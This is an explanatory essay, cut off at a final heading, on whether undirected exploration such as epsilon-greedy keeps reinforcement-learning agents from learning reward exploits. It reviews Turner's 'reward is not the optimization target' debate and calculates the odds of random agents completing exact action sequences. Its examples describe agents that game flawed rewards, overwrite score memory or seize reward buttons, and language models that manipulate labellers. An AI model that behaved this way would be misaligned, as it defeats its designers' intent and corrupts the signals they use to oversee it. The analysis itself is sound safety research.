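# Whether epsilon-greedy and other undirected exploration protect against reward exploits

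## Exploration, reinforcement and reward exploits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high scores come more often. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. Choosing what to try is called exploration. Epsilon-greedy is the best-known exploration rule and one of the simplest. The program picks a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

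When a score doesn't measure what the designer wanted, a program can earn a high score without doing the task, which is called a reward exploit. Some exploits take a single odd move, while others take a long, precise series of moves that random exploration is bad at producing. Whether this weakness keeps a program from learning the longer exploits, and how reliably, depends on how the program explores and how reward changes it.

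### The agent and the lock

The agent is the program that acts. A state is the situation the agent faces, and an action is a move available in that state. Reward is the number the agent receives after an action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is a table or, more often, a neural network that assigns a probability to every action in every state. An episode is one attempt from a starting state to an end, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the agent's current policy. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a state, or from an action in that state, until the episode ends. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value if reward usually follows.

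The running example is a lock with several stages. At each stage the agent has 18 keys, only one of which fits. The right key takes the agent to the next stage. A wrong key ends the episode, and the next episode begins at the first stage. Only the last stage gives a reward. The state is the stage, the action is a key, and the policy is a set of 18 probabilities for each stage. A series like this, in which one wrong action ends the episode, is an exact sequence.

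After an attempt, the training method makes the actions that preceded reward more probable. Suppose the policy gives each key a preference score and turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent tries key $a$, which had probability $\pi(a)$, and collects a total reward $G$. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient update (one that shifts the policy in the direction that raises expected reward) adds $\alpha G(1-\pi(a))$ to the score of the key tried and subtracts $\alpha G\,\pi(b)$ from the score of every other key $b$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. With 18 equally likely keys, the tried key gains $\tfrac{17}{18}\alpha G$ and each of the others loses $\tfrac{1}{18}\alpha G$, whether or not it would have opened the lock. If the attempt earned nothing, $G$ is zero and no score changes. An action that the agent never takes receives no update from its own consequences. Q-learning keeps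 an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and when these estimates are stored in a table, it changes only the entry for the action taken. In a neural network, all states share parameters, so what the agent learns at one stage can shift its choices at another.

### Four ways to leave the greedy action

The greedy action is the one the agent currently estimates to be best. An agent that always took it would never discover that it had underestimated another action, so training methods have the agent sometimes take other actions.

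At every step, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and draws uniformly from all actions with probability $\epsilon$. At the lock, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, each key other than the greedy one has a 1 in 180 chance of being chosen at each stage. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) attributes part of the rule's popularity to two properties. Its mechanics do not depend on how learning is going, and it leaves every sequence of actions possible, though some have a minute probability. The second property matters for safety because it means that epsilon-greedy can make an exploit improbable but can never rule it out.

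The greedy action also changes as the value estimates change. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes some of epsilon-greedy's success with neural networks to the instability of the network's value estimates, which causes additional exploration. An agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ may therefore explore more than its 10% rate of random actions suggests.

Softmax sampling, also known as Boltzmann exploration, replaces the coin toss with a graded preference. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

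$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{Q(s,a_i)/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ falls towards zero the agent becomes greedy, and as $T$ grows without limit all actions become equally likely. Say the agent estimates one key at 1 and the other 17 at 0. At a temperature of 1 it takes the favourite about 14 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 about 90 per cent. The difference from epsilon-greedy shows when the estimates differ among the also-rans. If a second key has an estimate of 0.8, softmax at temperature 0.2 picks it about a quarter of the time, whereas epsilon-greedy leaves it at 1 in 180 with all the rest.

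An entropy bonus works on the learning instead of on the choice. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability: it is zero when one key is certain and, in natural units, about 2.9 when all 18 are equally likely. *Agent Spaces* (2021) defines the method as adding the entropy of the action distribution, times a constant $\rho$, to the immediate reward:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = r + \rho\,h .$$

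The entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its policy spread out over several actions, and the agent explores by sampling from that policy. The bonus depends only on how spread out the policy is at that moment, so it does not reward novelty. The agent gets the same bonus in a state it has visited a thousand times as in a new one if the policy is equally spread out in both.

Noise can also go into the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its choices. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* as a way to make exploration more consistent, and reported that it helped three standard algorithms on discrete-action and continuous-control tasks. The agent acts with $\theta' = \theta + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and each one receives an independent random change of typical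 size $\sigma$. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies* (2018) explains that the agent draws the noise once, at the start of a rollout, and keeps it to the end. The agent therefore follows one slightly altered rule throughout the episode, whereas under epsilon-greedy it may take unrelated actions when it meets the same state twice.

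*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off that comes with that consistency. Independent noise at every step lets the agent sample many strategies within one episode but can decay into an inefficient random walk, while noise that lasts the whole episode shows what a strategy leads to in the long run. Dabney and colleagues found a simple compromise in which the agent draws a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, and this improved exploration in many environments. Random exploration comes in stronger and weaker forms, so a result about step-by-step epsilon-greedy does not necessarily apply to the others.

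### Undirected and directed exploration

None of these methods takes into account what the agent has yet to learn. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) shows this with two actions in two scenarios, where the agent's average value estimates are the same but their uncertainty differs. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration behave identically in both scenarios because they use only the averages. Thompson sampling uses the uncertainty too. It draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's range of belief and takes the action with the highest draw, so a poorly known action gets more trials than a well-known one with the same average. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) likewise classes epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration as undirected.

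The term comes from Sebastian Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University. As Amin and colleagues describe it, undirected methods use no exploration-specific knowledge and generally rely on randomness alone, while directed methods use knowledge about the learning process to steer the agent towards what it has not explored. According to a companion paper by Thrun and Moller, *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, a directed agent may prefer states that it has visited less often or less recently, or states where its predictions have been poor. At the first stage of the lock, an agent that keeps a tally of the keys it has tried needs at most 18 attempts to find the right one. An agent without a tally may keep trying keys that have already failed, so no number of attempts guarantees success.

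Thrun and Moller compared undirected and directed exploration on a simulated robot that had to get round an obstacle to a goal. Two equally good paths led there, and every collision sent the robot back to the start. Purely random exploration crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the resulting controller found neither path. A robot that nearly always followed its current best guess crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. The directed version used a second network, trained to predict where the robot's model of the room was inaccurate, and steered towards those places when the expected penalty was low. It crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both paths. This was one small room, and Thrun and Moller warned that many state spaces are too large to explore exhaustively even once, so directed exploration can greatly improve coverage but does not guarantee that every state is reached.

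The experiment also shows why researchers have usually considered random exploration less safe than directed exploration. Thrun and Moller compare it to a child that burns itself again and again because it is in its random phase, and Amin and colleagues similarly object that it leads robots to keep repeating unsafe actions. These concerns are about accidents during training. The inefficiency of random exploration might still make the finished agent less likely to have learned an exploit.

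Epsilon-greedy and softmax are clearly undirected. The entropy bonus is too, since it depends on the current policy and not on history, and *Agent Spaces* treats it as an undirected method. Parameter noise is disputed. Amin and colleagues leave it off their list of undirected techniques, and Dabney and colleagues group it with Thompson sampling because it persists over time and acts on whole value functions. But in its plain form, the noise comes from a fixed distribution that holds no information about which states or actions the agent has tried. If exploration is directed only when a record or estimate of the unknown guides the choice, plain parameter noise is undirected, however well it performs. Variants that adjust the noise during training need a closer look, since the adjustment could bring in such information.

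### What counts as a reward exploit

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment and does not do the intended task. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its winning moves was so unconventional that some onlookers suspected an operator's mistake. The move was not an exploit, because it earned reward by helping to win the game, which was the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, and argues that the same optimisation process produces the breakthroughs and the exploits.

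Dharna and colleagues distinguish between an agent that games its training signal and one that breaks the intended constraints of its environment. In the first case, the environment works as intended but the reward measures the wrong thing. Their example is a household robot whose designer wants everything put where it belongs but rewards it for reducing visible clutter, so it can score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. In the second case, the environment has a bug that lets the agent do something its developers believed to be impossible. They describe the categories as overlapping, and a designer who had thought of the bug could often have written a reward that accounted for it.

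Interference with the reward signal should be treated separately from exploitation of a flawed reward, because the two need different remedies. An agent interferes with the signal when it acts on whatever produces or carries the score, such as the counter, the file or the person who gives the rating. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulate labelling systems to maximise their apparent performance. A better description of the task can repair a flawed reward, but it doesn't prevent an agent from changing the score if the agent can write to the place where it is stored.

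All three kinds of exploit can occur in the lock. Suppose the designer wants the agent to work through the stages and fetch a parcel from behind the door, but rewards it for opening the door. An agent that opens the door and leaves the parcel has exploited a flawed reward. If a programming error makes one particular wrong key at the second stage open the whole lock, an agent that uses that key has exploited a bug. And if a certain sequence of a dozen keys overwrites the memory that holds the score, an agent that enters the sequence has interfered with the reward signal.

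These exploits differ greatly in how far they are from ordinary behaviour. The abandoned parcel is on the way to the intended task, so any agent that learns to open the door will reach it. The faulty second stage is one stray keypress off the normal route. The memory overwrite takes twelve exact actions with no reward along the way, and the chance of entering such a sequence at random shrinks with every key added. The kind of exploit does not determine this distance, though, since a designer could leave the score counter one key away or put a flawed reward at the end of a sequence that no agent would find by chance.

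The distance to an exploit also changes during training, because the agent explores by deviating from its current policy. An exploit ten keys away from an untrained agent is one key away once ordinary rewards have taught the agent the first nine.

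## The argument that an untried exploit is never reinforced

Training can draw only on the agent's own attempts. If an agent never enters the twelve keys that overwrite the score, it never receives the reward for doing so, and it seems that nothing could then teach it to enter them. The central step of this argument comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner was arguing against a different idea, that trained agents will want reward for its own sake, and the essay contains only part of the safety argument.

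### Reward as reinforcement

Turner imagines a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers credit assignment, the part of training that identifies which computations contributed to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. While the agent clears rubbish, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the press strengthens routines for finding rubbish and picking it up. Turner argues that even if the agent later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no reason to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a routine for obtaining presses. On this reward-as-reinforcement view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not by itself become the agent's goal.

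Turner sets a demanding standard for evidence against his view. A "reward optimizer", in his sense, reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. The household robot that hides clutter may have acquired only a habit of hiding things, which would not meet this standard. In a December 2025 follow-up on his website, TurnTrout, he calls such behaviour specification gaming and distinguishes it from reward optimisation. He says the "reward hacking" observed in language models happens often and is almost entirely specification gaming.

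So Turner could be right about what agents want, and most reward exploits could still be possible. If the robot once shoves a toy into a cabinet and is rewarded, reinforcement strengthens that behavior, whatever the robot wants. The argument gives a reason to expect protection only until the agent first performs the exploit, so it matters a great deal whether exploration leads the agent to try it.

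### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a learning method is certain to arrive at the policy with the highest expected reward. If those conditions held in practice, every sufficiently rewarding exploit would end up in the policy. Turner illustrates the point with value iteration, which keeps a table of state values and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours:

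$$V(s)\leftarrow \max_a\,\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes distant reward count for less. At the lock, the first pass assigns a value to the last stage, the next pass assigns one to the stage before it, and so on back to the start. Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough passes, the drug's value propagates back to the agent's current state, and the policy then leads the agent to the drug.

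Turner answers that real training does not meet the conditions. He argues that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build general agents that explore that way. General agents therefore need not try wireheading, a form of interference with the reward signal, and he concludes that the theorems do not apply even in spirit.

That conclusion is too strong for training in a simulator, where an agent can destroy itself and restart a million times. Value iteration doesn't explore, because it computes from a complete description of the environment. Q-learning must explore, and the standard convergence guarantee for its tabular form requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. Epsilon-greedy meets that requirement at the lock, so with unlimited attempts the agent will enter the twelve keys. The safety argument therefore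 depends on training being too short for this to happen, a quantitative claim that Turner does not make.

### The five premises

In full, the argument needs these premises:

1. The exploit requires a long exact sequence of actions.
2. The agent's exploration is undirected.
3. No intermediate reward, learned model or prior knowledge points towards the exploit.
4. Training does not reinforce behaviour that the agent never samples.
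5. The number of attempts in training is small compared with the odds against the sequence.

If all five hold, the agent will probably finish training without having performed the exploit and without having learned to perform it.

Only the fourth premise is close to anything Turner states. In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes policy-gradient training as raising the probability of rewarded actions on the observations that the agent makes. Oliver Sourbut puts this most precisely in a comment, saying that such methods cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of generalisation. Turner also expects exploration to be incomplete, but because thorough exploration would be ruinous, not because random search is weak. He comes near the third premise when he doubts that an agent early in training would have any computations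 about reward for training to strengthen, though he has since withdrawn this doubt for language models. The safety argument adds the length of the sequence, the undirected exploration and the limited budget. Someone can therefore accept everything Turner says about reward and still find the safety argument hopeless for a system that explores well or already has information about where the exploit is.

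### Whether training leaves untried behaviour alone

The policy gradient, as Turner gives it, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $J$ for the expected reward. The expectation covers every rollout the policy could produce, weighted by its probability, so even a very unlikely exploit has a small place in it. In practice, though, the training program averages over the rollouts that the agent has made. If the exploit is not among them, its reward contributes nothing at all.

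An untried exploit is never reinforced, by construction, but rewards and penalties for other actions can still change its probability.

Penalties are the simplest case. If a wrong key loses a point, the signs in the policy-gradient update reverse, and the 17 keys the agent did not try all become more likely. Q-learning can come close to a search if its table starts at zero. A penalized key then has a negative estimate and untried keys remain at zero, so the greedy action is always a key that has not yet failed. With twelve stages and 17 wrong keys at each, a purely greedy agent gets through after at most 204 failures. Its value table records what it has tried, so its exploration is in effect directed, even without a novelty bonus. This doesn't happen in the original lock, where wrong keys carry no penalty.

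Generalisation is harder to rule out. After an update on action $a$ in state $s$, the log-probability of a different action $a'$ in a different state $s'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\approx\alpha G\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s').$$

In a table, the two gradients involve separate parameters, so their product is zero, but in a network the product can be nonzero. If it is positive, reward for $a$ makes $a'$ more likely even though the agent has never been in $s'$. Suppose brass keys fit the first six stages and the network learns a general preference for brass. If the remaining six stages also need the brass key, the agent may open them on almost its first attempt, and the length of the sequence will provide very little protection.

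Turner himself expects updates to follow the abstractions that a network already has. His example is someone who already runs from wolves and, after a bear frightens them, learns to run from large furry animals in general. The product can also be negative, in which case training pushes the agent away from an exploit it has never seen. How often training pushes towards such an exploit is an empirical question that reasoning about sampling can't answer. Training is more likely to push the agent towards an exploit that resembles rewarded behaviour than towards an arbitrary string of keys.

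### Strengthening a habit instead of an act

Turner describes reward as strengthening computations, whereas the safety argument is about sampled acts. The difference matters because one computation can produce many acts, including some that never occurred in training.

Wei Dai, another commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected using the example of an agent that observes its reward as well as being updated by it. If the agent has developed curiosity, it may notice that its reward depends on its behaviour and consider trying to raise it. It might reject the idea at first, but a slight change to its parameters that made it accept would increase its expected reward, so training should move it towards accepting. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, replied that if the agent never explores accepting the idea, there is no gradient towards acceptance.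 Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, disagreed with Pope. He imagined a single parameter for how hard the agent pursues reward, and argued that the gradient would clearly raise it.

Both can be right, depending on what the agent has sampled. If reward-seeking computations already affect its behaviour on ordinary tasks, and help there, then ordinary rewards strengthen them even if the agent has never tried the exploit. If those computations have no effect on anything it does, the sampled rewards don't strengthen them. Turner replied that Gray had assumed the crucial part, that the network already has a direction corresponding to caring more about reward. He added that the agent might already collect the available reward through simpler habits it learned earlier, which would leave little for training to improve.

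Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that incomplete exploration would only teach an agent to complete tasks instead of seeking reward if the two coincided perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes thought early experience could still determine what the agent pursues, since reward and task completion may go together at first and the agent may come to pursue either or both. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible where reward and task completion diverge only if the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible where small divergences occur all the time. For instance, when people rate an agent's answers, it can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

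Finnveden's distinction seems to me the most damaging to the safety argument. A policy may never sample a remote exploit during training, yet still learn from hundreds of minor ones a general habit of looking for whatever earns reward.

### Planning towards states the agent has never visited

A model-free method learns which actions to take, or how much they are worth, without learning to predict what they lead to. A model-based method learns or is given a model of the environment and uses it to compare possible futures before acting. If an agent's model predicts that a twelve-key sequence will change the score, the agent can choose that sequence without having entered any part of it, however unlikely it was to find the sequence at random. But the plan depends on the model, which may be wrong about states the agent has never visited.

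The pseudonymous writer gwern based an objection to Turner on model-based methods, asking in what sense a tree search, which examines branching sequences of future moves, does not optimise reward. Turner conceded the point for searches that score the ends of their branches with the true reward, and said he should have stated at the start that he was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods. The essay has included that restriction since September 2023, and names two such methods, REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO.

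They continued to disagree about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines tree search with a neural network's estimates of who is winning. In a note to the version on his TurnTrout website, Turner says he does not expect reward optimisation from a search that relies on such learned estimates, and suggests that it depends on how much of the computation is search done at the time of acting. To gwern, the network only stores earlier search results. With enough search, the program reaches finished games, where the true result corrects any error in the estimates.

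That holds in the limit, but a program with only seconds to move stops searching well before then. The dispute matters less for exploration than it seems to, because even a search guided by imperfect estimates can find sequences that the agent has never played. However, it can't find an exploit that its model leaves out. For example, a search through the rules of Go can't find a bug in the computer that records the score.

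Later, gwern argued that the claim fails even when restricted to model-free training, because such training can produce a policy that adapts to reward by itself. In gwern's example, an agent chooses between two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the payouts. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, receives its past rewards as input and trains through many swaps. When the payouts change again, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen, because it has learned to work out which lever pays. Similarly, an agent trained by an undirected method could learn to keep track of what it has tried, in which case "undirected" would no longer describe how the agent explores.

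### What pretraining changed

In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward. He wrote that if the agent puts rubbish away in a blue room, one might as well expect it to think about making the wall blue. He noted that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, a network already trained to predict large amounts of text.

In a 2025 addition to his essay on TurnTrout, Turner says he had not realised that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning. He adds that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. In a December follow-up, he withdraws his earlier argument outright. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early to become a system's main goal, and that early systems know nothing about reward, but language models already know the concept when reinforcement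 learning begins.

Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the early knowledge of reward, he cites the possibility that models absorb the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI from their training text, and says that deliberately making a model prioritise reward would probably be easy. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. A system would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

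The concession affects the safety argument as well as the question of what a model wants. A pretrained model samples its actions at random from a distribution that human text has already shaped. A long command that uniformly random typing would almost never produce may therefore be one of the model's more likely first attempts. In that case, the premise that no prior knowledge points to the exploit is false, and a calculation that treats every action as equally likely gives the wrong probability.

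### Chance, access and choice

An agent may fail to use an exploit because it never finds it by chance, because something denies it access, or because it chooses not to try. In response to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Charlie Steiner proposed a test in which these three cases can look identical. An agent in a grid world does a simple task near its starting point. Elsewhere in the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons that determines the reward. In 99 per cent of episodes the system sets the buttons according to whether the agent did the task, and in the rest it sets them to give a random reward. An agent that learned to set the buttons itself could collect the reward without doing the task.

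Steiner expected a plain gradient-trained agent to learn the task but almost never learn the buttons if random presses usually led to very bad rewards. If random presses were roughly harmless, he expected a sizeable share of such agents to learn the buttons. He expected a similar share of model-based agents to learn them even when wrong settings led to bad rewards, and he expected much more success from Agent57, a system designed to explore difficult games. He made these predictions for a possible bet and reported no results. Turner said they sounded much like his own.

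If the agent left the buttons untouched, that would not show which protection was at work. The agent might never have stumbled on a useful pattern, in which case more attempts or better exploration could change the outcome. A wall might block the agent, in which case exploration would make no difference unless the agent found a gap. Or the agent might have worked out what the buttons do and left them alone because pressing them would interfere with something it had learned to pursue. This last protection depends on the agent's aims, and an agent that pursues a clear floor would not have that reason to avoid hiding the clutter.

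Turner draws on all three. He expects exploration to be incomplete, would keep the reward button out of reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it, and expects a sufficiently reflective agent to leave it alone after that. On his account, exploration has to stay poor only until the agent has formed other aims. Steiner doubted that those aims would hold. He thought Agent57 would press the buttons once it had worked out how, because the changes that let an agent succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, closely resemble those that make it behave as if reward motivated it. Turner had not examined Agent57 but expected otherwise. If Steiner is right, improving an agent's exploration makes it both more likely to find an exploit and less likely to leave it alone.

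## How improbable an exact action sequence is under random exploration

The fifth premise of the safety argument is that training is too short for random exploration to be likely to find the exploit. For an exact action sequence, the odds can be calculated from the number of actions, the number of steps and the agent's exploration rate.

### The odds on a single attempt

An agent that chooses uniformly among $A$ actions picks the right one with probability $1/A$. Its choices are independent, so it completes $k$ exact steps with probability $A^{-k}$. With 18 keys, the chance is 1 in 18 for one step and 1 in 324 for two. For the twelve-key sequence that overwrites the score, it is about 1 in $10^{15}$.

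Under epsilon-greedy, each non-greedy action has probability $\epsilon/A$, which is lower than the $1/A$ of uniform random choice. At the lock, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 1 in 180. A run of $k$ such actions has probability $(\epsilon/A)^k$, a formula that Dabney and colleagues also give. For all twelve keys, that is about 1 in $10^{27}$.

Some steps of an exploit may coincide with what the agent does anyway. The greedy action has probability $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/A$, which is about 0.906 here, so a sequence with $k$ non-greedy steps and $m$ greedy ones has probability

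$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^{k}\left(1-\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^{m}.$$

If ordinary training has already made nine of the twelve keys the greedy choice, the chance of entering all twelve rises from 1 in $10^{27}$ to about 1 in 14 million. A designer who counts every move in an exploit, rather than only those that depart from the current policy, can vastly overestimate the protection.

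The formula also assumes that the agent has a settled greedy action. In the original lock, no key has produced a reward at first, so every estimate is zero. If the agent breaks ties at random, its greedy choice is also a uniform draw, and each key has a 1 in 18 chance whatever the value of epsilon. The chance falls to 1 in 180 only when the agent has learned to prefer some other key.

Under softmax sampling, the probabilities of the individual actions multiply in the same way. In the earlier example, with one key valued at 1, the others at 0 and a temperature of 0.2, each other key has about a 1 in 165 chance of being chosen. Epsilon-greedy gives every action a probability of at least $\epsilon/A$, but softmax has no fixed minimum, so the probability of an unused action can fall almost to zero as the policy comes to favor others.

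### Fifty million decisions

Suppose the agent makes $N$ decisions and an attempt at the exploit can begin at any of them. The expected number of completions is then

$$N\left(\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^{k}.$$

For 50 million decisions, 18 actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 8.6 expected completions of a three-step exploit, 0.05 of a four-step exploit and 0.0003 of a five-step one. Each further step multiplies the number of decisions needed by 180, so the agent would have to make nine billion decisions to expect 8.6 completions of the four-step exploit.

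When completions are rare and roughly independent, an expected number $\lambda$ corresponds to a probability of about $1-e^{-\lambda}$ that at least one occurs. The agent is nearly certain to hit on the three-step exploit, has a chance of about 5 per cent with the four-step one, and about 0.03 per cent with the five-step one. The change from near certainty to near impossibility takes only two steps. Setting the expected number to one gives the length at which it happens:

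$$k=\frac{\ln N}{\ln(A/\epsilon)}.$$

For 50 million decisions that is 3.4 steps. For a trillion decisions, 20,000 times as many, it is still only 5.3.

The assumption that an attempt can begin at any decision is nearly correct for the lock, because nearly every episode ends with the first key and the agent is almost always back at the first stage. It would be wrong for an exploit that is available at only one moment in each episode. If episodes last 1,000 decisions, 50 million decisions contain 50,000 opportunities, and the expected number of three-step completions drops from 8.6 to under 0.01. A rare starting condition can therefore protect as well as an extra step or so in the sequence.

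### Early training and parallel runs

Designers often start training with epsilon near 1 and lower it as the agent learns. Because the formula raises epsilon to the power $k$, this short early phase can add more expected completions than the rest of training. One decision at $\epsilon=1$ adds as much to the expected number of four-step completions as 10,000 decisions at $\epsilon=0.1$. The table compares the main phase of training with two possible early phases, assuming 18 actions and an exploit made up of non-greedy steps.

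| Exact steps | 50 million decisions at ε = 0.1 | 1 million decisions at ε = 1 | 1 million decisions as ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8.6 | 171 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.0000015 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The agent would probably perform the four-step exploit during the first 2 per cent of training, although a calculation based only on the final value of epsilon would make it seem out of reach. However, early exploration is likely to find only exploits close to the starting point, because an agent that acts at random doesn't get far in most tasks. By the time the agent can reliably reach places that require ordinary progress, epsilon is usually low.

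Parallel training multiplies $N$. A hundred independent runs of 50 million decisions each would complete the four-step exploit an expected 4.8 times, and the chance that at least one run finds it rises from about 5 per cent for a single run to 99 per cent. If the designer then keeps the highest-scoring run, that choice favours a run that learned the exploit. If the runs update one shared policy, a discovery in any of them can change the policy for all.

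Even so, 180 runs make an exploit only one step longer reachable than a single run does. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes training in simulation over millions to trillions of episodes as routine. A trillion attempts would on average produce several completions of a five-step exploit at odds of 1 in 180 per step, or of a nine-step exploit at 1 in 18. An exploit of twelve exact steps would remain out of reach at either odds, but at 1 in 18 a trillion attempts would be too few by a factor of about a thousand, which more computing power could plausibly make up.

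### Why one success may be enough

The first completion takes far more attempts than any other part of learning an exploit. With three stages, a wrong greedy key at each and $\epsilon=0.1$, a tabular Q-learning agent that updates after every action needs about 5.8 million attempts on average to complete all three for the first time. The reward then raises the agent's estimate for the third key, which becomes greedy if the update is large enough.

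From then on, the agent needs only two departures to reach the third stage, a 1 in 32,400 chance. When it gets there, the new value of that stage raises the estimate for the second key. The agent then needs only one departure, a 1 in 180 chance, to reach the second stage and raise the estimate for the first key. This remaining learning takes well under 1 per cent as many attempts as the first success did. An improbable exploit is therefore likely to remain entirely unlearned until the agent succeeds by chance, and may become habitual soon afterwards.

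A neural network may learn less efficiently from rare successes, since other updates can overwrite what it learned. But the chance of at least one completion is the safer figure for estimating the risk, because one completion may be enough.

### Exactness matters more than length

All the figures so far assume that one mistake ends the attempt. Replace the lock with a corridor of $n$ squares in which the agent can go forward or back, so that a mistake costs it one square. Let $d_j$ be the expected number of random moves before the agent first gets from square $j$ to square $j+1$. At the closed end, half the moves run into the wall, so $d_0=2$. Further along, half the moves go forward at once, and the other half leave the agent one square back with both squares to cover:

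$$d_j=1+\tfrac12\,(d_{j-1}+d_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_j=d_{j-1}+2.$$

These add up to an average of $n(n+1)$ random moves for the whole corridor, so the number of moves grows with the square of the corridor's length. A 50-square corridor takes 2,550 moves on average.

If a wrong move instead returns the agent to the start, the agent needs 50 correct moves in a row, and the expected number of moves is $2^{51}-2$, or about 2.3 quadrillion. The shortest route is still 50 moves and the agent still has two actions, so the only difference is how far a wrong move sets the agent back.

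This second version is a standard test problem called the chain. Liu and Brunskill (2018) use it in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* to show that random exploration can be inefficient even when there is a short route to every state. They studied Q-learning agents that act entirely at random for a fixed period and then entirely greedily, and asked how long the random period must last. They measure this by the covering length, the number of steps after which the agent has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state.

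The covering length stays manageable when a random walk visits every state reasonably often and no severe bottleneck separates one part of the environment from another. According to Liu and Brunskill, the first condition holds if the actions leading from one state to another can be paired with equally effective actions leading back. Most grid worlds have this property, and so does the corridor. The chain lacks it, and a random walk there visits each state about half as often as the one before.

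An exploit at the far end of a building is therefore poorly protected if the agent can wander there and retrace its steps, but well protected if reaching it takes the same number of moves through a series of trapdoors.

This can change if the corridor agent has learned to prefer going back. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it then goes forward only 5 per cent of the time, and each extra square multiplies the expected time by about 19. Ten squares would take about 7 trillion moves, against 110 for a purely random walk. Liu and Brunskill make a similar observation about combination locks, where greedy actions can undo useful exploration for a very long time and leave epsilon-greedy no better than random play, and probably worse. Mistakes that can be undone therefore weaken the protection only if the agent's greedy actions don't keep undoing its progress.

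The required sequence can also be more or less exact. If three of the 18 keys fit at each of twelve stages, uniform random play gets through all twelve about once in 2.2 billion attempts, compared with once in a quadrillion when only one key fits. The gains at each stage multiply, so allowing a few extra actions at every stage can remove most of the protection.

Undirected exploration also protects less against exploits that repeat one action if the exploration rule itself repeats actions. Under standard epsilon-greedy, the chance of pressing the same key twelve times is 1 in $10^{27}$, the same as for any other specific series of twelve exploratory actions. In the preferred version of Dabney and colleagues' action-repeating rule, the probability of repeating an action for $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$. With that rule and $\epsilon=0.1$, the chance of starting a run of at least twelve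 presses of one particular key is about 1 in 3,400 at any decision, so the agent would carry out the twelve-press exploit thousands of times in 50 million decisions. The rule is still undirected, and it is far less helpful for finding an exploit that needs twelve different keys.

### What the worst-case theorems prove

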